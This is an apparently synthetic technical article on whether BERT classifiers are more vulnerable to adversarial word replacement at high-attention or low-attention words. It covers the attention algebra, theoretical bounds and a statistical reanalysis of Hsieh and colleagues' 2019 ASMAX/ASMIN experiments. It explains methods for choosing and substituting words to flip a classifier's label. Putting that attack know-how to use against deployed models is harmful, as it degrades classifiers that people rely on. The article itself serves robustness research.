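# Attention scores and adversarial text attacks on BERT: are high-attention or low-attention words vulnerable?

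## Attention scores and word-replacement attacks

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a small edit to a text that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, although a human reader would answer as before. For example, replacing one word of a restaurant review with a near-synonym can change the classifier's label from positive to negative. Many of these attacks target BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), a language model that Google researchers published in 2018 and that others have since adapted to classify reviews, news articles and other texts. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that updates its representation of each word using a weighted mixture of its representations of all the words in the text. These weights are called attention weights.

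Attention scores look useful to an attacker because anyone with a copy of the model can print them, and they seem to rank the words of a sentence by how much the model uses each one. An attacker deciding which word to replace could choose the highest-scoring word or, less obviously, the lowest-scoring one. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tried both in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. However, a word's "attention score" is less clearly defined than it sounds because of how BERT computes the weights.

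### From words to attention weights

BERT splits a text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Most tokens are whole words, but rare words are split into fragments. BERT also adds two special tokens, [CLS] at the start of every input and [SEP] at the end of each sentence. [SEP] therefore also separates the two sentences when a task involves a pair, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model then converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers it learned during training. *BERT* (2018) describes the vector that enters the network as the sum of three embeddings, one each for the token, its position in the sequence, and the sentence it belongs to.

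These vectors pass through a stack of layers. BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions published in 2018, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The "first layer" is the one closest to the input words, and the "last layer" is the one closest to the output. A classifier built on BERT computes the label solely from the vector that the last layer produces at the [CLS] position, so a word can affect the label only through that vector.

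Each layer contains an attention step, whose design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At every position the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only to set the weights, while the values are the content that the layer mixes. For a pair of positions *i* and *j*, the attention logit is the raw product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*:

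$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$$

The attention weight is what the softmax function makes of that logit:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions in the text. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training because dot products of high-dimensional vectors tend to be large, and large inputs push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The attention output at position *i* is the weighted sum of all the values, $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

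Suppose the scaled logits from one position to three words are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Every weight is above zero, and the weights from one position always sum to 1, so if one word's logit rises, the weights of all the other words fall even when their own logits stay the same.

A layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, and each parallel copy, called a head, has its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues introduced multiple heads because a single head has to average over everything that might be relevant at a position, while several can pick up different relations at once. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so it computes 144 tables of attention weights for every input.

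The residual connection around the attention step also matters for attacks. The layer adds the attention output to the incoming vector instead of replacing that vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with a residual connection of its own. As a result, even if a word receives tiny weights from every position, its vector carries on at its own position and may receive large weights in a later layer.

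### One word, several attention scores

An attention head gives a weight for every pair of positions, but an attacker wants one number per word. That number, the word's attention score, combines attention weights over positions, heads and sometimes layers. There is more than one reasonable way to combine them.

This example uses the three-word review "loved the food" and invented weights for one attention head, head A. Each row shows how one position distributes its attention, and each column shows the attention one token receives.

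| From \ to | [CLS] | loved | the | food | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| loved | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| food | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| [SEP] | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| *Column average* | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

If the score is the column average, "food" scores higher than "loved" (0.36 against 0.17). If the score is the weight in the [CLS] row, "loved" scores higher (0.40 against 0.20). Both measures are reasonable. The column average reflects a word's part in everything the head computes, while the [CLS] row reflects only what goes directly into the vector that eventually yields the label, and this vector goes to the classifier without further mixing only in the last layer. Researchers have used both approaches. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019)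 measures the average attention that each head directs at a type of token, while *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examines the weights that [CLS] gives out in the last layer.

A second head, head B, has a [CLS] row that gives 0.05 to "loved", 0.45 to "the" and 0.10 to "food" (the rest goes to the special tokens). Averaged over both heads, the [CLS] row gives 0.225 to "loved", 0.275 to "the" and 0.15 to "food". The top word is now "the", which had the lowest score of the three in head A by either recipe. The lowest is now "food", which had the highest column average in head A. These numbers were chosen to make the rankings change, but real models have 144 tables rather than two, and an experiment that attacks "the most-attended word" tests only one of many recipes.

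Special tokens also complicate ranking words by attention. According to *What Does BERT Look At?*, often more than half of a head's attention goes to [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas. An attacker cannot replace [CLS] or [SEP], so attackers usually ignore their columns and rank the words by the remaining attention. If 60% of the attention in a 20-word review goes to special tokens and punctuation, the words average 0.02 each, and the gap between the top two may be very small. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, warns against drawing conclusions from word-to-word attention alone if the attention to special tokens affects the prediction. It also reports that special tokens look less dominant when researchers measure the size of the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone. That makes sense, since a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing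 to the mixture.

BERT splits rare words into fragments, each with its own column in the attention matrix. Summing the fragments' scores, unlike averaging them, favours words with many fragments, so the choice between the two can change which word ranks highest.

### How a word-replacement attack works

Most word-replacement attacks have two steps, word selection and replacement (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*). The attacker first looks for the word that the classifier's decision depends on most, then tries substitutes for it until the label changes. If none works, the attacker typically keeps the most damaging substitute and moves to the next word in the ranking.

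The choice of which words to replace matters because there are far too many possible edits to try them all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. With 20 words and 10 substitutes per word, that is more than 600 billion billion. An attacker who ranks the words well may need to try only the 10 substitutes for each of a few words.

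The edit must also leave the meaning alone. Changing "loved the food" to "hated the food" will flip the label, and rightly so, which makes it no attack at all. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write the requirement as two conditions on the altered text $X_{adv}$:

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

$F$ is the classifier, Sim measures how similar the two texts are, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the attacker sets. The attacker also wants human readers to assign the same label as before and to find the new text fluent. Sim usually compares vectors that a second neural network produces from the texts, which only approximates comparing their meanings. *WADBERT* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious web requests, reports similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 for altered requests from one attack, but notes that such scores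 do not guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still does what the original did.

The standard measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs whose prediction the attack changes. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the attack reduces that to 45, the success rate is 50%. Some papers, including *RL-ATTACK* (2026), instead report the model's accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Papers commonly also report the share of words changed, the similarity to the original text, and the number of queries, which is how many times the attacker ran the model.

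An attack's success rate depends on both how it chooses words and how it replaces them, which makes attacks hard to compare. Yoo and colleagues point out that looser replacement rules supply more candidates and so raise the success rate, however the words were chosen. A high success rate for an attention-based attack is therefore weak evidence that attention found the right words. The evidence is stronger if another selection method does worse with the same replacement rules and the same model. Any ranking should at least beat random selection.

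The information an attacker can use to choose which words to replace depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and architecture. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) defines black-box access as seeing only the predicted label and the probabilities. Choosing words by attention normally takes white-box access, because attention weights are internal to the model. But an attacker with white-box access can compute much else besides attention, so attention has to compete with two established methods, one of which also works with black-box access.

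Greedy selection (GS) masks or deletes each word in turn and picks the one whose removal changes the model's output probability most. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces each word with a mask token, while TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) deletes it. GS works with black-box access but requires one query per word before the attacker tries any substitutes.

A word's gradient score is the size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that word's embedding. It measures how steeply the loss would change with a small change in the embedding. Computing the score requires white-box access, but Yoo and Qi (2021) explain in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a single forward and backward pass through the network gives the scores of all words.

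### The two guesses

Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that models like BERT rely heavily on attention, so replacing the word with the highest or lowest attention score could seriously damage a prediction. The ASMAX attack replaces the word with the highest score, and the ASMIN attack replaces the word with the lowest.

ASMAX is the more intuitive attack. The attention output is a weighted sum, so changing the value with the largest weight should, other things being equal, change the sum most. Hsieh and colleagues give no separate argument for ASMIN, but it may work because attention weights sum to 1. A word with a weight of 0.6 can gain at most 0.4, while a word with a weight of 0.02 can gain up to 0.98, and any gain reduces the weight on other words. A replacement that happens to produce a large logit could therefore draw attention away from the words that had supported the correct label.

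Tests of these guesses usually compare BERT with a recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. The LSTM classifier of Hsieh and colleagues has a single attention layer on top that gives each word one weight, so there are no rows, columns or heads to choose between.

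## How one changed word acts through an attention layer

When an attacker replaces a word, the vector at that word's position changes. Attention carries the change to the other positions, and the attention weights determine how much reaches each one. The calculation for a single head shows why an attacker might target the most-attended word, and why the least-attended word is a more reasonable target than it seems.

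### A small change

Suppose the attacker changes the word at position $j$, and consider the head's output $z_i$ at some other position $i$. Let $x_j$ be the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and let it move by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The head computes both the value $v_j = W_V x_j$ and the key $k_j = W_K x_j$ from this vector, so the change reaches $z_i$ along two paths. On the value path, $v_j$ moves by $W_V\varepsilon$. On the logit path, the key moves by $W_K\varepsilon$, which shifts the scaled logit $s_{ij}/\sqrt{d_k}$ by

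$$\lambda = \frac{q_i \cdot W_K\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

No other logit in row $i$ changes, because the query $q_i$ and the other keys stay as they were. The softmax then changes $a_{ij}$ by $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})\lambda$ and every other weight $a_{im}$ by $-a_{im}a_{ij}\lambda$. Adding up the weighted values gives the change in the output:

$$\delta z_i = \underbrace{a_{ij}\,W_V\varepsilon}_{\text{value path}} \; + \; \underbrace{a_{ij}\,(v_j - z_i)\,\lambda}_{\text{logit path}}$$

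The derivative in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) contains the same two terms. Both include the factor $a_{ij}$, which supports the intuition behind ASMAX. In the invented weights for "loved the food", the [CLS] row of head A gave 0.40 to "loved" and 0.10 to "the", so the same small change in the value vector moves the [CLS] output four times as far at "loved" as at "the".

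The logit path is slightly more complicated, because $z_i$ already contains some of $v_j$. Let $r_i$ be the attention-weighted average of all the values except $v_j$. Then $v_j - z_i = (1-a_{ij})(v_j - r_i)$, so the logit path grows with $a_{ij}(1-a_{ij})$. That product peaks at a weight of 0.5 and is the same at 0.98 as at 0.02. If a word already holds nearly all the attention, raising its logit can add little to its weight, and lowering the logit slightly removes little.

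Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) find the same pattern for whole rows of weights in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, a study of attention in image models. They bound how much a small change in the logits can change the softmax output. The bound is highest, at 1/2, when two positions share the attention equally. It approaches zero when one position has all the attention or when many positions have a little each. So more attention always means more influence on the value path, but on the logit path this is true only up to a weight of one half.

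### A whole word

A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, but swapping one word for another, such as "food" for "meal", moves the vector by a finite amount. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, the effect of the swap can be far from what the derivative predicts.

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the scaled logit, and write $a$ for the word's old weight. The replacement multiplies the word's exponential by $e^{\Delta}$ and leaves the others alone, so the new weight is

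$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{\Delta}}{1 - a + a\,e^{\Delta}}$$

With $a = 0.02$ and $\Delta = +4$, the new weight is about 0.53, whereas the derivative predicts about 0.10. With $a = 0.50$ and $\Delta = -4$, the new weight is about 0.02, whereas the derivative predicts $-0.50$, which is impossible for a weight. Replacing a word can thus raise the attention weight at its position from almost zero to more than half, or lower it from half to almost zero.

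| Old weight | Δ = −4 | Δ = −2 | Δ = +2 | Δ = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A change of 4 is modest compared with what is possible with trained weights. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) estimates $R^2\gamma$ for pretrained BERT and GPT-2, a text-generating transformer, where $R$ is the length of the vectors entering the layer and $\gamma$ comes from the eigenvalues of the matrix that combines queries and keys. The estimate is on the order of 100 to 1,000, and scaled logits can reach at least this size when the vectors point in the right direction. Real words need not point in those directions, so this is evidence that large jumps are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

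The output of the head depends on the new value as well as the new weight. Since the other words keep their proportions among themselves, $r_i$ does not change, and the exact change in the output is

$$z_i' - z_i = a'\,(v_j' - r_i) \; - \; a\,(v_j - r_i)$$

where $v_j'$ is the value of the replacement. The attacker removes what the old word contributed and adds what the new word contributes. If $a$ is large, removing the old contribution does damage by itself, unless the replacement happens to restore it. If $a$ is close to zero there is almost nothing to remove, and all the damage has to come from the replacement. The attention scores of the original text reveal $a$ but not $a'$. ASMIN is therefore a bet on finding a replacement that attracts attention.

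This makes ASMIN plausible, but it doesn't make it the better attack. A fairer comparison uses the same replacement in either place, not the same $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ depends on the old word as well as the new one. Suppose one word has weight 0.50, another has 0.02, and the rest share 0.48. A replacement that would raise the 0.02 word to 0.53 leaves the dominant word with 0.24. If the attacker replaces the dominant word instead, the new word gets a weight of 0.69, because the word with the largest weight is gone, and the dominant word contributes nothing. This assumes that the replacement has the same logit in both places, although position embeddings will shift it somewhat. An attacker may still prefer to replace the low-attention word if the dominant one carries the meaning that the edit has to preserve.

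### The theorem of Hsieh and colleagues

Hsieh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why one changed word should do limited damage. They argue that most of the logits will barely change if the word vectors are spread out enough, even though changing a word can affect all the attention scores.

They consider one layer with one head. The input is $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of dimension $d$, and they use the plain query-key product without dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The attacker adds $\Delta x$ to the vector at position $\bar{j}$. For every other position $i$, exactly one logit changes, and it changes by the product of $x_i$ with a vector $u$ that is the same for every row:

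$$s'_{i\bar{j}} - s_{i\bar{j}} = x_i^\top u, \qquad u = W^Q (W^K)^\top \Delta x$$

Theorem 1 assumes that the $x_i$ are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere and that the length of $\Delta x$ is at most $\delta$. Writing $C = \|W^Q\|\,\|W^K\|$ for the product of the two matrix norms, it gives two bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|s'_{i\bar{j}} - s_{i\bar{j}}| \le \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P\big(|s'_{i\bar{j}} - s_{i\bar{j}}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \frac{C\delta}{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}$$

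In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. A few of the $x_i$ may line up with $u$ and have a large change in their logits, but most will not. Hsieh and colleagues therefore call the resulting change "sparse."

The printed proof mistakenly uses the root mean square of a coordinate as its mean. It defines $a_1$ as the mean of the first coordinate of $x_i$, which by symmetry is also the mean of every other coordinate. It then sets the sum of the squares of these means to 1, which would make each mean $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. But each coordinate of a point on the sphere is as likely to be positive as negative, so these means are all zero. The means of the squares sum to 1, because every point has length 1, so each coordinate has a root mean square of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

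The theorem survives the correction. By symmetry, the average of $(x_i^\top u)^2$ is $\|u\|^2/d$. Jensen's inequality implies that the average size of a quantity is never more than its root mean square, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i^\top u| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(x_i^\top u)^2} \;=\; \frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; \frac{C\delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The probability bound follows from Markov's inequality, as in the original. For large changes, the corrected argument also gives a stronger bound, $C^2\delta^2/(\epsilon^2 d)$, by Chebyshev's inequality.

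### How far the theorem applies to BERT

The assumption of evenly scattered vectors is doubtful. If the vectors share a common component $m$, it shifts every row's logit by the same amount, $m^\top u$, and the change is no longer sparse. Some sharing is hard to avoid after the first layer, because attention has mixed every vector from the same pool of values. Even in the first layer, the query for [CLS] is fixed, because [CLS] is the same token at the same position in every input. An attacker with white-box access can therefore work out in advance which words attract attention from [CLS].

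The theorem also assumes that $\Delta x$ is fixed independently of the other words. This assumption fails when an attacker tries many replacements and keeps the most damaging one, because the choice then depends on those words. If the chosen $\Delta x$ aligns $u$ with a particular $x_i$, that row's logit can change by as much as $C\delta$, which for BERT-base, with $d = 768$, is about 28 times the bound on the average.

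Hsieh and colleagues present the theorem as a result about small perturbations. The bound holds for any $\delta$, but it is only useful if $C\delta$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$. They argue that $C$ should not be too large because training usually penalises large weights. The estimate by Castin and colleagues suggests that $C$ is large: after rescaling BERT's vectors to unit length, it corresponds to a $C$ of at least about 100 for scaled logits. Two unrelated unit vectors are about 1.4 apart, so for a whole-word replacement the theorem's bound on the average logit change is at least $100 \times 1.4/28$, or about 5. That is more than the change of 4 that raised a word's attention weight from 0.02 to 0.53. The actual changes may well be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

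Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only part of what a changed word does. It bounds the logit path and leaves out the value path, which reaches every position because every attention weight is above zero. It also excludes the changed word's own row. At that position the query changes, so every logit in the row can change at once, and the derivative has an extra term:

$$\sum_m a_{jm}\,(v_m - z_j)\,\frac{(W_Q\,\varepsilon)\cdot k_m}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

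The weights in this term measure how much the changed word attends to each position, not how much other positions attend to it. Even if no other position attends to the changed word, the output at its own position can still change a lot. The residual connection carries that change to later layers. This effect also favours ASMIN, and it cannot be seen in first-layer attention scores.

The own-row term is also the one that can grow without limit. In a one-dimensional example from Kim and colleagues, the vector at position $i$ is zero, so its attention is uniform and the extra term is proportional to the variance of the inputs. That variance is about 67 for inputs of 0, 10 and −10, and about 6,700 for 0, 100 and −100. Kim and colleagues conclude that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, meaning no fixed limit on the ratio of output change to input change. A limit does exist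 if the inputs stay within a bounded region, and Castin and colleagues point out that a transformer's normalisation steps keep them in one.

This algebra covers only one layer because it assumes that only one input vector has changed. By the second layer, all of the input vectors may have changed, so every logit in every row can change. Hsieh and colleagues observe this spread in BERT. Each layer also has 12 heads, which gives 12 chances for some row to respond strongly.

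Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a recurrent network, where changing one word alters every later state. But they apply different standards to the two, counting any change in the recurrent network but only large changes in the attention logits. If any change counts, changing one word alters every position under attention too, through the value path. The theorem also doesn't help an attacker choose between ASMAX and ASMIN, since $C\delta/\sqrt{d}$ is the same whether the changed word had the highest or lowest attention score in the sentence.

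### Longer texts and deeper networks

Hahn (2019) removed several of these restrictions in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. His Lemma 5 covers any fixed number of layers and heads and makes no assumption about how the vectors are distributed. If one input symbol other than the last changes, the final layer's output at the last position changes by at most $O(1/n)$, where $n$ is the input length, so the limit shrinks in proportion as the text gets longer. Hahn says the lemma considerably widens the scope of the result by Hsieh and colleagues.

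The proof starts from the fact that, for fixed parameters, no logit can exceed some size $A$. An attention weight is then largest when its own logit is $A$ and all the others are $-A$:

$$a_{ij} \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)\,e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}$$

The proof then goes up layer by layer. The changed position may change by a constant amount, but every other position gives it a weight of order $1/n$ at most and so changes by order $1/n$. The printed step compares the two attention outputs and treats the attention weights as unchanged, although they do change. The result still holds because, at an unchanged position, the weight on the replaced word is at most of order $1/n$ both before and after, and the other logits move by order $1/n$.

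The takeover example shows how the constant and the text length interact. In a 50-word text where every scaled logit is −2, each word has a weight of 0.02. Raising one logit to +2 gives that word a weight of 0.53, which is exactly the limit for $A = 2$. The same replacement gives a weight of 0.10 in a 500-word text and 0.01 in a 5,000-word text. With $A = 5$, $e^{2A}$ is about 22,000, so the limit hardly restricts the weight at the 512 tokens that BERT accepts. Hahn stresses that the results are asymptotic and need not be conclusive for practical systems.

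The lemma's transformer also differs from BERT. Hahn and Rofin (2024) note in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the $O(1/n)$ bound holds for transformers without layer norm, but BERT uses layer norm throughout. Layer norm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If the deviation is small, the division magnifies small differences, so a change of order $1/n$ need not stay small. Hahn and Rofin add that the bound underestimates what transformers can do. It implies that FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit of a string, should be hard to learn, yet transformers learn it well. Classifying a review whose label depends on a single word is a similar task.

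Hahn and Rofin's own result concerns sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping one bit changes the answer. PARITY asks whether a string has an even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer and the sensitivity is $n$. For FIRST it is 1. They prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, tiny changes to its parameters turn it into a different and usually less sensitive function. Training is therefore unlikely to reach such parameters or stay at them.

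*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) extends this by proving that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity strings, where few or no single-bit flips change the output. The result also rules out FIRST for long enough inputs, since every string has one bit that decides the output. This seems to conflict with the success that Hahn and Rofin describe, but the theorem concerns arbitrarily long strings and fixed parameters, while experiments use limited lengths.

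Recurrent networks also tend towards low sensitivity. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) reports that randomly initialised LSTMs compute less sensitive functions than expected by chance. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) finds that this tendency is stronger in random transformers than in random LSTMs. These results agree in direction with the claim by Hsieh and colleagues, but they concern bit strings and mostly untrained networks.

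A model with low sensitivity can still be vulnerable to attack. A model that computes FIRST ignores every position but one, so an attacker who knows that position can flip the answer every time, while one who picks a position at random succeeds with probability $1/n$. The fewer decisive words a text has, the more an attack depends on choosing the right word. None of these sensitivity results uses attention scores to identify the decisive word.

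Castin and colleagues come closest to making that connection. They prove that for inputs of bounded size, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$. One way to reach that rate is for a constant fraction of all positions to put their attention on a single token, so that changing it moves all their outputs together. This supports ASMAX, with the column average as the attention score, at least for small changes and for damage summed over all positions. The $\sqrt{n}$ bound doesn't contradict Hahn's $1/n$, which takes effect only once the text is long compared with $e^{2A}$. The $\sqrt{n}$ growth can persist up to lengths of about $e^{2R^2\gamma}$, which is longer than any real text when $R^2\gamma$ is 100 or more.

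Sensitivity grows more slowly with length on real text. Castin and colleagues fed BERT passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles, and computed how strongly individual attention layers could amplify a small change. The amplification grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so a passage ten times as long was about 1.8 times as sensitive, compared with 3.2 times in the worst case. They reached the worst-case rate with artificial inputs in which one vector differed from $n-1$ identical ones. But they built those vectors directly in the layer's input space, and an attacker restricted to real words may be unable to produce them.

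## The 2019 test of replacing the most-attended and the least-attended word

The algebra doesn't show whether high-attention or low-attention words are more vulnerable, so answering this takes an experiment. Hsieh and colleagues ran one in which each attack on a classifier could change only one word. They wanted to know whether attention scores reveal which words are vulnerable, and whether models like BERT withstand attacks better than recurrent networks.

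### Models and attacks

The main task was to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Hsieh and colleagues attacked three classifiers: BERT, with 93.7% accuracy on the test set, the LSTM with an attention layer (90.7%), and a smaller BERT (87.3%). The smaller BERT had three layers and learned only from the labelled reviews, without pre-training on a large body of general text. They included it to isolate the effect of pre-training, but it also has a quarter as many layers as the full BERT, so either difference could explain why the two behave differently.

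The second task used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). BERT reached 83.5% accuracy and the LSTM 76%. The smaller BERT performed too poorly to be included.

For each task they drew 100 random test examples that all the models had classified correctly, so one percentage point in the results is one text.

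The attention attacks on BERT work as follows:

1. Run the original text through the model and average the attention weights of the first layer over its 12 heads.
2. Turn the averaged matrix into one attention score per word.
3. Pick the word with the highest score (ASMAX) or the lowest (ASMIN).
4. Replace that word with another from the vocabulary and run the model again, repeating until the label changes.

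Each attack has two variants, which differ in how they choose the replacement word. ASMAX-GR and ASMIN-GR (for "greedy replace") try random words. ASMAX-EC and ASMIN-EC (for "embedding constraint") look for the word that least changes the model's embedding of the whole sentence. These two measure the change by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two vectors.

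Hsieh and colleagues do not state how they carried out step 2. The [CLS] row and the column average can rank the same words differently, as in the "loved the food" example. The scores they plot for the six words of one review, "I truly enjoyed my visit here", add up to 0.71. Either method could give that total, with the remainder going to special tokens and punctuation. They also don't explain how they scored words that BERT splits into fragments, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess.

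They compared these attacks with four others:

- **RANDOM** replaces a random word with a random vocabulary word. Each trial makes a single replacement, and the reported rate is an average over many trials.
- **LIST** tries synonyms from a fixed list, first for the first word, then for the second, and so on, with only one word changed at a time.
- **GS-GR** picks a word by greedy selection, using a vector of zeros as the blank. It then tries random words in that position until the label changes or the vocabulary runs out.
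- **GS-EC** selects the word in the same way but replaces it under the embedding constraint.

ASMIN-GR, ASMAX-GR and GS-GR differ only in how they choose the word to replace, so any difference in their success rates on the same model comes from that choice or from chance.

### Success rates

| Task and model | RANDOM | LIST | ASMIN-GR | ASMAX-GR | GS-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, LSTM | 1.1% | 27% | 16% | 62% | 79% |
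| Yelp, BERT | 0.8% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 52% |
| Yelp, BERT without pre-training | 1.0% | 15% | 32% | 35% | 53% |
| MultiNLI, LSTM | 17.8% | 63% | 57% | 78% | 95% |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 9.2% | 56% | 53% | 54% | 75% |

ASMAX beats ASMIN in every row, but the margin is large only for the LSTM. Greedy selection beats both attention attacks everywhere.

The EC variants' results are all within 3 points of their GR counterparts. This would make sense if both variants try most of the vocabulary before stopping, because they would then succeed on the same texts and differ only in the replacement word they choose. The EC results are therefore closer to a second run of the same test than to independent confirmation. On MultiNLI, the EC variants reverse BERT's order, with 52% for the lowest-attention word and 51% for the highest. Hsieh and colleagues write that ASMAX remains superior on MultiNLI, which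 is true of the LSTM but not of BERT.

They also overstate their results when they report that both BERT models are consistently harder to attack than the LSTM, including with attention-based attacks. ASMIN succeeds on 32% of reviews against the BERT without pre-training but on only 16% against the LSTM. Their claim does hold for the best attention-based attack on each model, which succeeds on 35% of reviews against this BERT and 62% against the LSTM.

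### Which gaps are larger than chance

With 100 texts, a gap of a few points can easily be luck. If the two attacks had used separate samples, the standard error of BERT's 6-point gap on Yelp would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11 \times 0.89}{100} + \frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points. The same calculation for each row gives:

| Task and model | ASMAX-GR minus ASMIN-GR | Standard error |
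|---|---|---|
| Yelp, LSTM | 46 points | 6.1 |
| Yelp, BERT | 6 points | 4.9 |
| Yelp, BERT without pre-training | 3 points | 6.7 |
| MultiNLI, LSTM | 21 points | 6.5 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 1 point | 7.1 |

Both LSTM gaps are more than three standard errors wide. None of the BERT gaps reaches even one and a half.

Because both attacks ran on the same 100 reviews, a sharper test is to count only the reviews where one attack succeeded and the other failed. Hsieh and colleagues don't report that count, but the totals limit it. In the most favourable case for ASMAX, it flipped all 11 reviews that ASMIN flipped, plus 6 more. If the attacks were equally effective, a 6–0 split in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. If ASMIN flipped just one review that ASMAX missed, the split is 7–1, and the probability of a result at least that lopsided rises to 7%. The evidence that BERT's most-attended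 word is more vulnerable than its least-attended word is therefore weak. An experiment with separate samples would need about 500 reviews per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point gap.

### The weak spots that attention missed

The evidence for a gap between attention and greedy selection is much stronger. GS-GR changed BERT's label on 52 of the 100 Yelp reviews, so at least 52 were vulnerable to a one-word replacement. There may have been more, because greedy selection tries only one position per review. ASMAX-GR, which replaces the most-attended word, succeeded on 17 reviews, so it worked on at most a third of the 52 that greedy selection broke.

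GS-GR fails only after it has tried every word in the vocabulary. Hsieh and colleagues don't say whether the attention attacks follow the same rule, but they presumably do. If so, in 83 of the 100 reviews, no word in the vocabulary could change BERT's label by replacing the most-attended word.

Against the LSTM, ASMAX-GR succeeded 62 times and greedy selection 79 times. ASMAX-GR also did fairly well against BERT on MultiNLI, with 54 successes to greedy selection's 75. But ASMIN-GR had 53 successes on the same sentence pairs, so high attention can't be what made those words good targets.

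LIST gives another hint about how much position matters. It could try every word in the text but could use only synonyms, whereas the attention attacks had to replace a word picked by its attention score but could choose the replacement freely. On MultiNLI, the free choice of position helped more, and LIST changed BERT's label on 56 pairs, more than any attention attack. On Yelp the order was reversed, with 6% for LIST and 11% for the least-attended word.

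Choosing by attention also saves an attacker very little work in this setting. Greedy selection on a 20-word review takes 20 extra runs of the model, while the search for a replacement can take as many runs as there are words in the vocabulary, up to 30,000 for BERT.

### Why the LSTM was different

ASMAX probably works on the LSTM because the attention layer produces a single weighted sum that goes straight to the classifier. In "I truly enjoyed my visit here", the LSTM gives "enjoyed" a weight of 0.53, four times as much as any other word, so replacing it removes about half of what the classifier receives. BERT's first-layer weights feed 11 more layers before the classifier, although ASMAX-EC did even worse with last-layer scores, succeeding less than 10% of the time. BERT's scores for the same review are also more evenly spread. The highest is 0.23, for "truly", while greedy selection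 replaced "enjoyed", which scored 0.13.

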